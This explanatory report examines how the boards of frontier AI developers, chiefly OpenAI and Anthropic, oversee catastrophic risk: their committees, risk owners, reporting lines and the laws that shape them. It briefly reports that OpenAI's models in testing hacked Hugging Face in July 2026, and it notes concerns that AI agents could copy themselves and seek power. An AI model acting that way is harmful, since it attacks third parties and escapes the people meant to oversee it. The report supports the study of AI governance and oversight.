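# Measuring whether AI developers' boards engage with catastrophic AI risk

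## What boards do and what engagement with catastrophic risk means

A board of directors oversees a company's executives and can appoint and remove its chief executive. At a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, the board also oversees catastrophic risk, which is the risk that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale. Outsiders see little of this work because directors meet in private and companies rarely publish what they discussed. To judge whether a board takes the risk seriously, outsiders have to rely on indicators, which are observable evidence of engagement, such as a committee or a count of meetings.

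### Directors, executives and committees

Executives run the company day to day. They hire staff, draw up budgets and choose which models to train. Directors set the company's priorities, approve its largest decisions and hold executives to account. Most directors do this part-time, alongside other jobs. Some people are both executives and directors. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and sits on its board, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs its board. Directors who hold no executive post are called non-executive directors.

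A full board does not have time to study every subject, so it delegates some to committees, which are small groups of directors with a written remit to examine one area and report back. The most familiar is the audit committee, which reviews the accounts. Some boards also have a risk committee, whose powers vary considerably between companies.

Directors get most of their information from executives. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives (the agents) do the work and hold the information, and they may tell the board what they expect it to like. At a frontier developer, staff below the executives can also filter information. Schuett points out that the people who build a model often also test it for dangerous capabilities,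 and that they have strong incentives to release it quickly. A pause would be very expensive, so staff who judge whether the safeguards are adequate have a reason to find that they are. A worrying result may pass through the researchers who ran the test, a manager who summarised it and an executive who chose what to present before it reaches the directors.

Sending the board more reports does not necessarily help. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", which boards can suffer when several internal and external checkers report to them without coordinating. This can leave some risks unchecked despite the number of reports.

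### Who sits at the top of the main developers

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation has controlled the business since a restructuring in October 2025. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed the restructuring, says that only the Foundation can appoint these directors but that it is not the only party that can remove them. The Foundation was still in control in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

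The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI company have mostly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of OpenAI's governance, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors without a seat on the company's board. The two business leaders the Foundation recruited in 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on aligning AI systems with human interests, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, but the Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

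Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation. Its board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of those four seats was vacant in early October. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic created the trust because it thought the public benefit form was too weak by itself. It argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form lets directors balance the public interest against shareholder value but does not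 make them accountable to the public.

Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, so Alphabet's directors, who also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing, have final authority over its models. At Meta, the founder Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair, and his shares carry a majority of the votes. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, a "rocket-and-AI company" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*) that sold shares to the public in June 2026.

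These arrangements make a board's engagement harder to measure. Anyone scoring "OpenAI's board" has to specify which board, because the committee that oversees safety belongs to the Foundation, not the company. Directors at Alphabet and SpaceX divide their time between AI models and unrelated businesses, so little recorded engagement with catastrophic risk might reflect a crowded agenda more than indifference. Where one shareholder can replace the directors, as at Meta, a board can understand a risk well and still have little power to overrule him.

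### Catastrophic risk and the risks boards usually discuss

The outcomes that count as catastrophic are fairly specific. A model might give a malicious user real help in developing a biological weapon. It might find and exploit weaknesses in the software that hospitals or power grids depend on. Schuett also describes concerns that AI agents (systems that act with some autonomy) could one day copy themselves, acquire resources and seek power. He notes that some people think these dangers are exaggerated, or at least small at present. Some developers take them seriously in public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has warned its technology could one day kill up to 8 billion people.

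Most company boards that discuss AI focus on risks other than catastrophe, such as employees pasting customer records into a chatbot, an expensive AI project that nobody uses, or a hiring tool that breaks discrimination law. These harms fall largely on the company or on people it deals with, and boards can judge them by past experience. A catastrophe would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the company, and the damage could far exceed what the company could pay, so protecting the company's value gives directors too little reason to prevent it. Schuett observes that many catastrophic risks also have no precedent, so developers have to rely on forecasts.

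A survey that finds directors discussing "AI risk" at every meeting may therefore show nothing about catastrophic risk. Some events are also hard to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the company, calls this a "rogue AI controversy". A board could classify it as a cybersecurity issue or as a loss of human control, and any count of how often the board discussed catastrophic risk would depend on that choice.

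### Five steps of engagement

A board engages with catastrophic risk when it receives adequate information about the risk, understands it, questions management about it, makes or changes decisions where needed, and follows up to see whether those decisions took effect. Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, directors who misunderstand a test result can still have a lively discussion and pass a firm resolution that are both based on the mistake.

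A fictional example shows what evidence each step produces. A developer's safety team tests a new model and finds that in 6 of 40 attempts it gave the tester usable help with a difficult stage of growing a pathogen, which the previous model never did. Five days before the board meets, the company sends its seven directors a 90-page pack of papers, with the result on page 41. At the meeting, a director who trained as a virologist asks whether anyone outside the development team has repeated the test, and learns that nobody has. Another director has taken "below threshold" in the summary to mean that the model is harmless, and says nothing. The board postpones the release by three weeks so that an outside laboratory can repeat the test. The laboratory gets usable help in 9 of 40 attempts, and the executives add a filter for dangerous biology questions. At its next meeting, the board checks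 the filter's test results and approves the release.

| Step | Trace it leaves | What could leave the same trace without engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Information arrives | The pack, with its date and the result on page 41 | A pack that nobody opens |
| Directors understand it | Almost none, beyond the wording of one question | Seven directors who all misread "below threshold" |
| They question it | A line in the minutes: "The board discussed model safety" | A presentation followed by thanks |
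| They decide | A resolution, and a later release date | A postponement that management had already planned |
| They follow up | An agenda item and the laboratory's report | A report that the board notes without reading |

An outsider sees only that the model came out three weeks late, which a shortage of chips could also explain. Even someone with access to the minutes would learn little about the second and third steps, which distinguish an engaged board from a merely well-organised one. Companies tend to keep minutes brief because a court may read them.

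Good engagement can also leave almost no record. Suppose the virologist had asked her question and learned that an outside laboratory had already repeated the test with the filter in place and found nothing alarming. The board would have engaged just as well and approved the release on schedule.

### Structure, process and consequence

Indicators come in three kinds. Structural indicators describe what exists, such as a committee, a written remit or a director with relevant training. For example, KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Process indicators describe what happens, such as how often such a committee meets, how early it receives its papers and how much of the meeting goes to questions. Indicators of consequence describe what changes,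 such as a postponed release, a larger safety budget or a stricter safety framework (the developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk).

Structure is the easiest to check, often from a website or a stock market filing, but also the easiest to set up for show. Process reflects engagement more directly, but most of the evidence is internal to the company. Consequences matter most, but they are hard to attribute to the board, and a board that carefully examines a sound decision has no reason to change it. Scoring boards by how often they overrule management would reward those whose executives bring them bad proposals.

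Christiano's appointment shows the limits of judging a board by its structure. When OpenAI restructured, it agreed with the attorney general of California to add, within a year, a second Foundation director with no seat on the company's board. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as a gain for oversight, describing Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The appointment alone is consistent with either reading. Choosing between them would require knowing what he asks for, whether he gets it, and whether that changes any decisions.

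### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or when another person scores the same evidence. Suppose two analysts read the records of ten boards, mark each board "engaged" or "not engaged", and agree on seven. If each analyst marks half the boards as engaged, chance alone would produce agreement on about five. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. If different analysts scored two companies, an investor comparing the scores might be seeing a difference between the analysts rather than the boards.

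Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. The number of minutes a board spends on catastrophic risk is highly reliable, because two people with the same timed agenda will both write down 45. But if the directors spent those 45 minutes listening to a slide presentation, the number doesn't measure whether anyone understood or challenged it.

Reliability and validity often conflict. Whether a committee exists is easy to score consistently but only loosely related to engagement. The quality of a director's questions is a much closer measure of engagement, but scorers are more likely to disagree about it. Validity can also decline once people use a measure, because a company that knows investors look for a risk committee can create one that seldom meets. Determining whether any of these indicators is associated with better outcomes requires evidence, not just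 a plausible definition.

### Who would use the measures

Investors are one audience for such a measure now that Anthropic is publicly traded. The Tech Portal notes that public shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders or the trust, so they would use a measure mainly to decide what the shares are worth and what to ask the directors. Ordinary governance checklists don't suit Anthropic well. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its rules, and KSL reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. A checklist would fairly count that as a lack of independence, but it would not show how the board handles a dangerous test result.

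Regulators need measures that they can write into a condition and later verify, such as the requirement for a second Foundation-only director at OpenAI, which had a deadline and could be checked with a yes or no. Campaigners also use measures. Not For Private Gain published five indicators of whether OpenAI was taking its charitable mission seriously, to be followed in the year after the restructuring. Insurers who cover directors against lawsuits could use such measures to set premiums if the measures track the chance of a claim. Auditors would test whether a company's account of its board is true, so they need criteria precise enough for two auditors to reach the same answer.

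Boards could also assess themselves. Directors have the full board papers and minutes and remember who asked what, so they can examine the steps that leave little evidence outside the boardroom. But they would be judging their own work, and directors who misread a paper may not know it.

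## Named risk owners and reports to the board

A risk owner is the named person responsible for managing a particular risk. For the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the owner might be the executive in charge of releasing models, who chooses the safeguards, funds them and explains to the board if they fail. Without an owner, the testers may assume that the product team is dealing with a bad test result, while the product team assumes that the testers would have objected if it mattered.

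An executive risk officer is a senior executive who advises on risk decisions and challenges them but, unlike a risk owner, leaves the business decisions to others. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes the equivalent function in a bank as independent. That function identifies, measures and monitors risks, recommends ways to limit them and reports on them. Independence is useful because risk owners usually have commercial goals too. An executive with a launch date to meet may honestly conclude that a borderline result is acceptable, and the risk officer's job is to test that reasoning. Risk managers call the people who make the decisions the first line and the people who advise and challenge them the second line.

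### How a finding reaches the board

In the fictional case described earlier, the summary for the directors described a worrying test result only as "below threshold". A finding can come to seem less serious in this way at several points between the test and the boardroom.

A team that doesn't push a model hard during testing will underestimate its capabilities. In 2024, after a year under its safety framework, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic (2026) still lists this among the lapses in its policy's history and says it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

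Someone then decides whether the result is serious enough to pass on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amazon's commitment to report to senior leadership any evaluation that exceeds its threshold, so a result just below the threshold could go no further than the test team. The reports go to three people, none of whom sits on the board. One is the senior vice-president for model development, whose project the finding might delay.

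Executives then decide how to respond. At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends next steps to the company's leaders, who can also decide without it. If the board learns of a finding only after the executives have acted, it can still object, but it would have to reverse their decision rather than help shape it.

Some rules make it harder to play down findings in reports to executives or the board. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to giving its executives detailed test results at least every six months, so they should also learn of near misses. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board receives staff feedback along with the risk assessment. At least 200 employees see the unredacted assessment, and some of them would probably notice if it misstated their results.

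### What companies commit to in writing

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies from 0% to 100%. They judged written commitments rather than practice. Three of their criteria concern risk owners, executive risk officers, and reports to senior management and the board.

| Company | Risk owners | Executive risk officer | Reports to management and board |
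|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Cohere | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Microsoft scores highest on risk ownership because it delegates risk decisions to designated senior executives. Seven companies score 10% or less, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, scores zero on owners but 90% on a separate criterion for having a management committee that takes risk decisions. Both scores are possible because a committee can make careful decisions without anyone being personally answerable for them.

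Executive risk officers are even rarer. The median score is 0%, and only Anthropic scores above 25%. Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but Stelling and colleagues found the role's duties unclear.

The reporting scores are the easiest to misread, because the criterion covers reports to senior management as well as to the board. OpenAI scored 75% for reports to the Safety Advisory Group, and Amazon scored 50% for reports to executives. Anthropic also scored 75%, but its score does reflect material that reaches directors. Anyone using these scores to measure board engagement would need to separate the two audiences.

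A low score can also be unfair to a company that has a capable risk owner but has never said so publicly. Its directors would know whom to question, but outsiders could not check this.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic scored high for having a risk officer and middling for having risk owners, and both scores are based on one post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the company's policy, under which the officer approved decisions to train or deploy models and oversaw how the company carried out the policy. Approving those decisions is a risk owner's duty, while overseeing the policy is closer to a risk officer's. Under SaferAI's criterion, an executive risk officer should not be the risk owner, so the post should count less as an independent check the more clearly Anthropic's officer owns the risk.

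Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The officer's post is still hard to classify. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that staff have broken it. The same person can therefore help approve a release, decide what the policy required and receive a complaint that the release breached it.

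Anthropic partly protects against this by letting staff take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff", with no name or rank, so outsiders must look elsewhere to learn who holds the post and what else that person runs.

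### What Anthropic's board receives

The main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers what the company's models can do, what safeguards they have and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal experts draft it and other staff criticise it before the chief executive and the officer approve it. The board's role depends on the subject.

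| What goes to the board | When | The board's part |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, the executives' decisions and staff feedback | Promptly after the executives approve the report | Receives them |
| Risk Report that depends heavily on a comparison with competitors | When the executives want to go ahead on that basis | Must approve it, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Reports that staff may have broken the policy | Quarterly, or promptly if confirmed and material to safety | Receives them |
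| Changes to the policy | When the chief executive and officer propose them | Approves them after consulting the trust |

The timing of the first item has changed. Under version 2.2, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, the trust received the decision and the supporting reports before Anthropic went ahead with a deployment. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to notify the board and the trust promptly after approval, but the policy does not require that notice before a release. Risk Reports also follow a calendar rather than the release schedule. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy does not specifically require it to send that analysis to the board.

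The second item gives directors the most power. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. When this argument "plays a major role" in the decision, board and trust approval is required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, singles out this requirement as an additional oversight commitment. Because the officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, they may in effect decide whether the board gets a vote.

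Someone with access to Anthropic's records could compare the date directors received each Risk Report with the dates of the decisions it covered. This would be more informative than counting reports, because a board that always learns of decisions afterwards has little chance to change them.

### Rules in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's guidance separates the roles that Anthropic's officer combines. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four responsibilities in the chapter on safety and security:

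- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages the risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research, product development and other activities that create the risk also manage it, and give parts of the job to managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with this work and checks it, but does not run the activities that create the risk.
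- **Assurance:** internal auditors or similar staff, with outside assessors where appropriate, tell the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate.

The code also calls for the people who hold these responsibilities to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company can adapt the arrangement to its own structure. The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy may not show everything it has done to meet the code.

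California's SB 53 is less specific and leaves the choice of roles to the company. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that commits to less in its framework therefore has fewer commitments it could be fined for violating.

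SB 53 is more specific about how staff concerns reach the board. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report concerns about catastrophic risk, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses a director of wrongdoing does not have to be shared with that director. Anthropic's updates on possible breaches of its policy are also quarterly.

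New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, and later amendments brought the act close to California's law. Being responsible for compliance is narrower than owning a risk, because a company can comply with a weak framework. Neither law requires a risk officer who is independent of the business.

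### The Senior Managers Regime in UK banking

British law has required banks to name responsible individuals since March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, gives the background in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission concluded that no one is accountable when responsibility does not rest with an individual.

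Under the regime, regulators must approve the most senior people at a bank before they take up their posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these fit together. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to carry out their responsibilities. The regime also covers some non-executive directors, including the chairs of the board and of its risk and audit committees. A similar rule would require AI developers to name an executive who manages catastrophic risk and a director who is accountable for overseeing it.

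Three years after the regime began, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority interviewed 45 people at 15 banks and building societies. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* found that senior managers understood what they were accountable for, but many were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business. Some non-executive directors worried that the regime would draw them into running the bank. The regulator found evidence that banks had tightened their approval of new products, the kind of change that supporters of named risk owners at AI companies would hope to see. It did not check the interviews against documents, and it could not tell how far the regime had affected culture.

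The PRA's evaluation was more favourable. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour, and 94% of senior managers reported positive changes. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of some 1,500 institutions. A well-chosen sample of that size can still be representative. The bigger problem is that banks and their managers were telling their own regulator whether its rules had improved them. The PRA also surveyed its supervisors and reviewed regulatory data, which gave it some evidence from outside the banks.

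Evidence of personal consequences was weaker. The PRA could not show that the regime had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts after something went wrong, and firms made only limited use of formal notices of misconduct. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), a law firm's summary, adds that the PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervisors and acknowledges that cases take a long time to bring. The government still thinks the regime is worth keeping. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposes to reduce the regime's burden on firms without undermining its overall effect.

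The banking evidence supports the claim that naming people makes it clearer who is accountable, but whether it leads to better decisions is much less certain. AI developers also lack an important part of the British system, since no regulator has to approve the person they choose.

### Telling an owner from a title

A risk owner needs four things for the role to be more than a title. The first is authority to stop a release, because someone who can only advise cannot fairly be held responsible for the outcome. The second is enough staff and money to test the product teams' claims. The third is direct access to the board, including meetings without the chief executive, so that directors don't have to rely on the chief executive's summary of bad news. The fourth is protection from dismissal, such as a rule that only the board can remove the owner. Otherwise, the chief executive could get around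 a refusal by replacing the owner.

Anthropic's officer comes closest to having the necessary authority. Under Anthropic's policy, each Risk Report goes to both the chief executive and the officer for approval, which suggests that either could block it, but the policy does not state what happens if they disagree. The officer oversees whether the policy has enough resources, though Anthropic commits to no particular budget or team. The two executives send Risk Reports to the board jointly, and the officer has no right under the policy to meet directors alone. Anthropic promises to maintain the post and to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches, but it does not say who can dismiss the officer.

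OpenAI's framework, in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, has no single person to whom the test clearly applies. The closest match is the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend withholding a release but cannot order it. That power belongs to the company's leaders and to the board, which can reverse the leaders' decisions. SaferAI gave OpenAI 0% for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leaders, so the only access to the board that the framework describes is through executives. OpenAI has a whistleblower policy, but SaferAI found no commitment in the framework to protect people who use it.

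SB 53 provides some of the protection from dismissal that is missing at both companies. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It does not clearly protect an officer who refuses to approve a release but makes no such report.

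## Board committees and their powers

A risk owner or risk officer with direct access to the board will usually deal with its risk committee, if it has one. It is easy to check whether a board has such a committee, but the answer can be misleading because committees with similar names can have very different powers. One may only hear a presentation twice a year, while another can block the release of a finished model.

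### From a committee in name to one that can stop a launch

An analyst can record seven things about a committee: whether it exists, what its written mandate covers, how independent its members are, what information it has a right to see, whether it can pay for outside advice, whether it can delay or reverse a release, and how often it meets. The first six form a rough scale.

| Level | What the committee has | Where to find the evidence | What can still go wrong |
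|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A name and a list of members | Website or stock market filing | Nobody has defined its job |
| 2 | A written mandate that covers catastrophic risk | Published charter | Executives sit on it or decide what it sees |
| 3 | Independent members and a right to information | Charter, members' biographies and business ties | Members cannot check technical claims themselves |
| 4 | Its own staff or a budget for outside advice | Charter, or statements by the advisers | Executives can ignore its conclusions |
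| 5 | Power to delay, halt or reverse a release | Charter, contract or agreement with a regulator | It never uses the power |

A committee's meeting record helps show whether it uses its powers. A level 5 committee that met once last year may have done less than a level 3 committee that met every month.

Independence is harder to judge than the table suggests. Stock exchange rules mostly test whether a director works for the company or has a significant financial tie to it. A director can pass that test and still have reasons to avoid a quarrel with management. Not For Private Gain (2026) raises this concern about the OpenAI directors David Vélez and Robin Vince. Each runs a company that is a big enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website.

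A committee's power to stop a release can be stronger or weaker. If the committee has a right of approval, the company cannot release the model until the committee agrees. If it has only a right to halt, the release goes ahead unless the committee steps in, so its members have to learn of the danger and meet in time. A right to reverse a release may come too late, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies the public has downloaded.

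A committee may have features high on the scale but lack lower ones. For example, it may have the power to stop a launch but no staff to tell it when to do so. Recording each feature separately shows this gap, which a single high score would hide.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the board passed a resolution setting out the committee's authority.

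That resolution, dated 15 September 2024, serves as the committee's charter, though it isn't called one. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to release it. Part of its wording is public because the California Attorney General (2025) quoted it in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The committee's job includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" that apply to developing and deploying models.

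The memorandum dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to object to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI made several commitments about the committee in return for California's agreement not to object.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Approval | A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions |
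| Halting a release | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| Chair | The chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's |
| Information | The chair can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives what the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on AI safety and security |
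| Duty | On safety and security issues, committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff, models and services it reasonably needs, without charge, and the Foundation's board has the last word on what is reasonable |
| Notice | The Foundation warns California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority |

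These terms put the committee at level 5. Its right to halt a release even when the release meets the thresholds is especially valuable because the company writes the thresholds. A committee that could only enforce them could not block a release over a danger that the executives had failed to foresee. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, a vocal critic of the original restructuring plan, also says the committee's four members can block releases.

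The scope of the approval right is less clear, because OpenAI has not publicly explained which company actions relate to "safety and security". According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything the committee's members do and decide in that role. This definition determines which duty applies once a matter reaches the committee, but not which matters the company must send there. The contract between the Foundation and the company may specify those matters. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy, but the public has not seen the relevant wording.

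A power to halt releases also doesn't address dangers that arise before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so stopping a launch would not have prevented the attack. The committee's approval right may extend to training and testing, since its mandate covers development, but the memorandum explicitly gives it the power to halt only releases.

Some committee members are more independent of the company than others. Until Paul Christiano's appointment, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, so the committee's other members also sat on the board of the company whose products they might have to delay. Their duty to consider only the mission is meant to address this conflict, and OpenAI agreed to give directors who serve on both boards annual training, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide.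 An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a director voted to release a model because of the mission or because of near-term sales.

Kolter has rights to information and observation because he chairs the committee. The memorandum does not give these rights to the committee's other members, although most of them would have received the same papers as company directors. As an observer, Kolter has no vote on the company's board, so he can use what he learns there only through the committee or by persuading the directors.

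The committee also shows little public sign of having reached level 4. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although it has hired people for its grant-making. All the committee's members are part-time directors. The resources clause would let the Foundation demand more help, so a continuing shortage would be partly the Foundation's own choice. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, so it has used at least some of its power.

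The attorneys general of Delaware and California can watch for attempts to weaken OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California's memorandum with OpenAI requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the company, but it sets no minimum notice period for changes to the committee's authority. It also provides for the attorney general's office to meet regularly with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee and with senior people at the company, but not with the Safety and Security Committee.

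The memorandum requires the company to have its own Audit & Risk Committee, made up only of independent directors. An analyst who compiled a list of risk committees by searching for the word "risk" would find that committee and could miss the one with the power to halt a release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the board's committees. Its trustees are not directors, and its main power is to choose directors rather than to make decisions about models. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust held a special class of shares that let it elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The increases depended on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised.

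The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's appointees a board majority, but one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026. If the other six seats were filled, the trust's appointees held three of the six, too few to win a vote by themselves. A score for the trust's power should therefore count filled seats as well as authorised ones.

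The trust can also remove the directors it elects, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found the same limit in the company's share prospectus. If the trustees thought a planned release was too dangerous, they could advise the executives against it or ask the directors to intervene. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, but doing so could take weeks, while a release decision might take days.

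The trust must approve a Risk Report, along with the board, only when the report relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. Otherwise it receives the same material as the board. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society. The trust therefore has good access to information and strong influence over who sits on the board, but usually no power over a particular launch.

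Critics question the trust's independence and purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. When Anthropic created the trust, it allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so they would need other shareholders' support to reach that supermajority. Even if the founders never do this, trustees who know it is possible may hesitate to oppose them.

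Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. All four are known for work outside AI safety, although a physicist may well follow the technical arguments. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise.

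An older worry was that the trustees shared an outlook with Anthropic's leaders. In 2023 TheWrap noted that at least two trustees, including Christiano, had links to effective altruism, a movement Anthropic's leaders were also close to. Trustees can be slow to challenge people who think as they do, even if they own no shares in the company.

Anthropic's main defence is that the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can therefore weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'. In its stock market filing, it defends the founders' votes separately, calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It declined to comment for the Reuters article on the plan, which KSL carried. Its stated case addresses the fear that investors will capture the trust better than it addresses Mowshowitz's concern about the founders.

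Anthropic's board also has the safety and risk committee described earlier. Its two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are not executives. Knowing who the members are is enough to score the committee at level 1, but a higher score would require evidence of its mandate and powers.

### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

Listed American companies normally publish the charters of their main committees. Before each annual meeting, they send shareholders a proxy statement that describes the directors, the committees, how often the committees met and how the board oversees risk. These disclosures make listed companies easier to compare than private ones, but the categories they use are broad. In recent years, Alphabet has had an audit and compliance committee and Meta an audit and risk oversight committee. Microsoft has put responsible AI under a committee that also handles environmental,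 social and public policy matters.

All three committees have wide responsibilities, so they could meet often about accounting, privacy or carbon emissions and never discuss whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Someone comparing the companies would learn less from counting meetings than from checking whether each committee's charter covers decisions to train and release models, whether the committee receives test results directly, and whether it can stop a launch.

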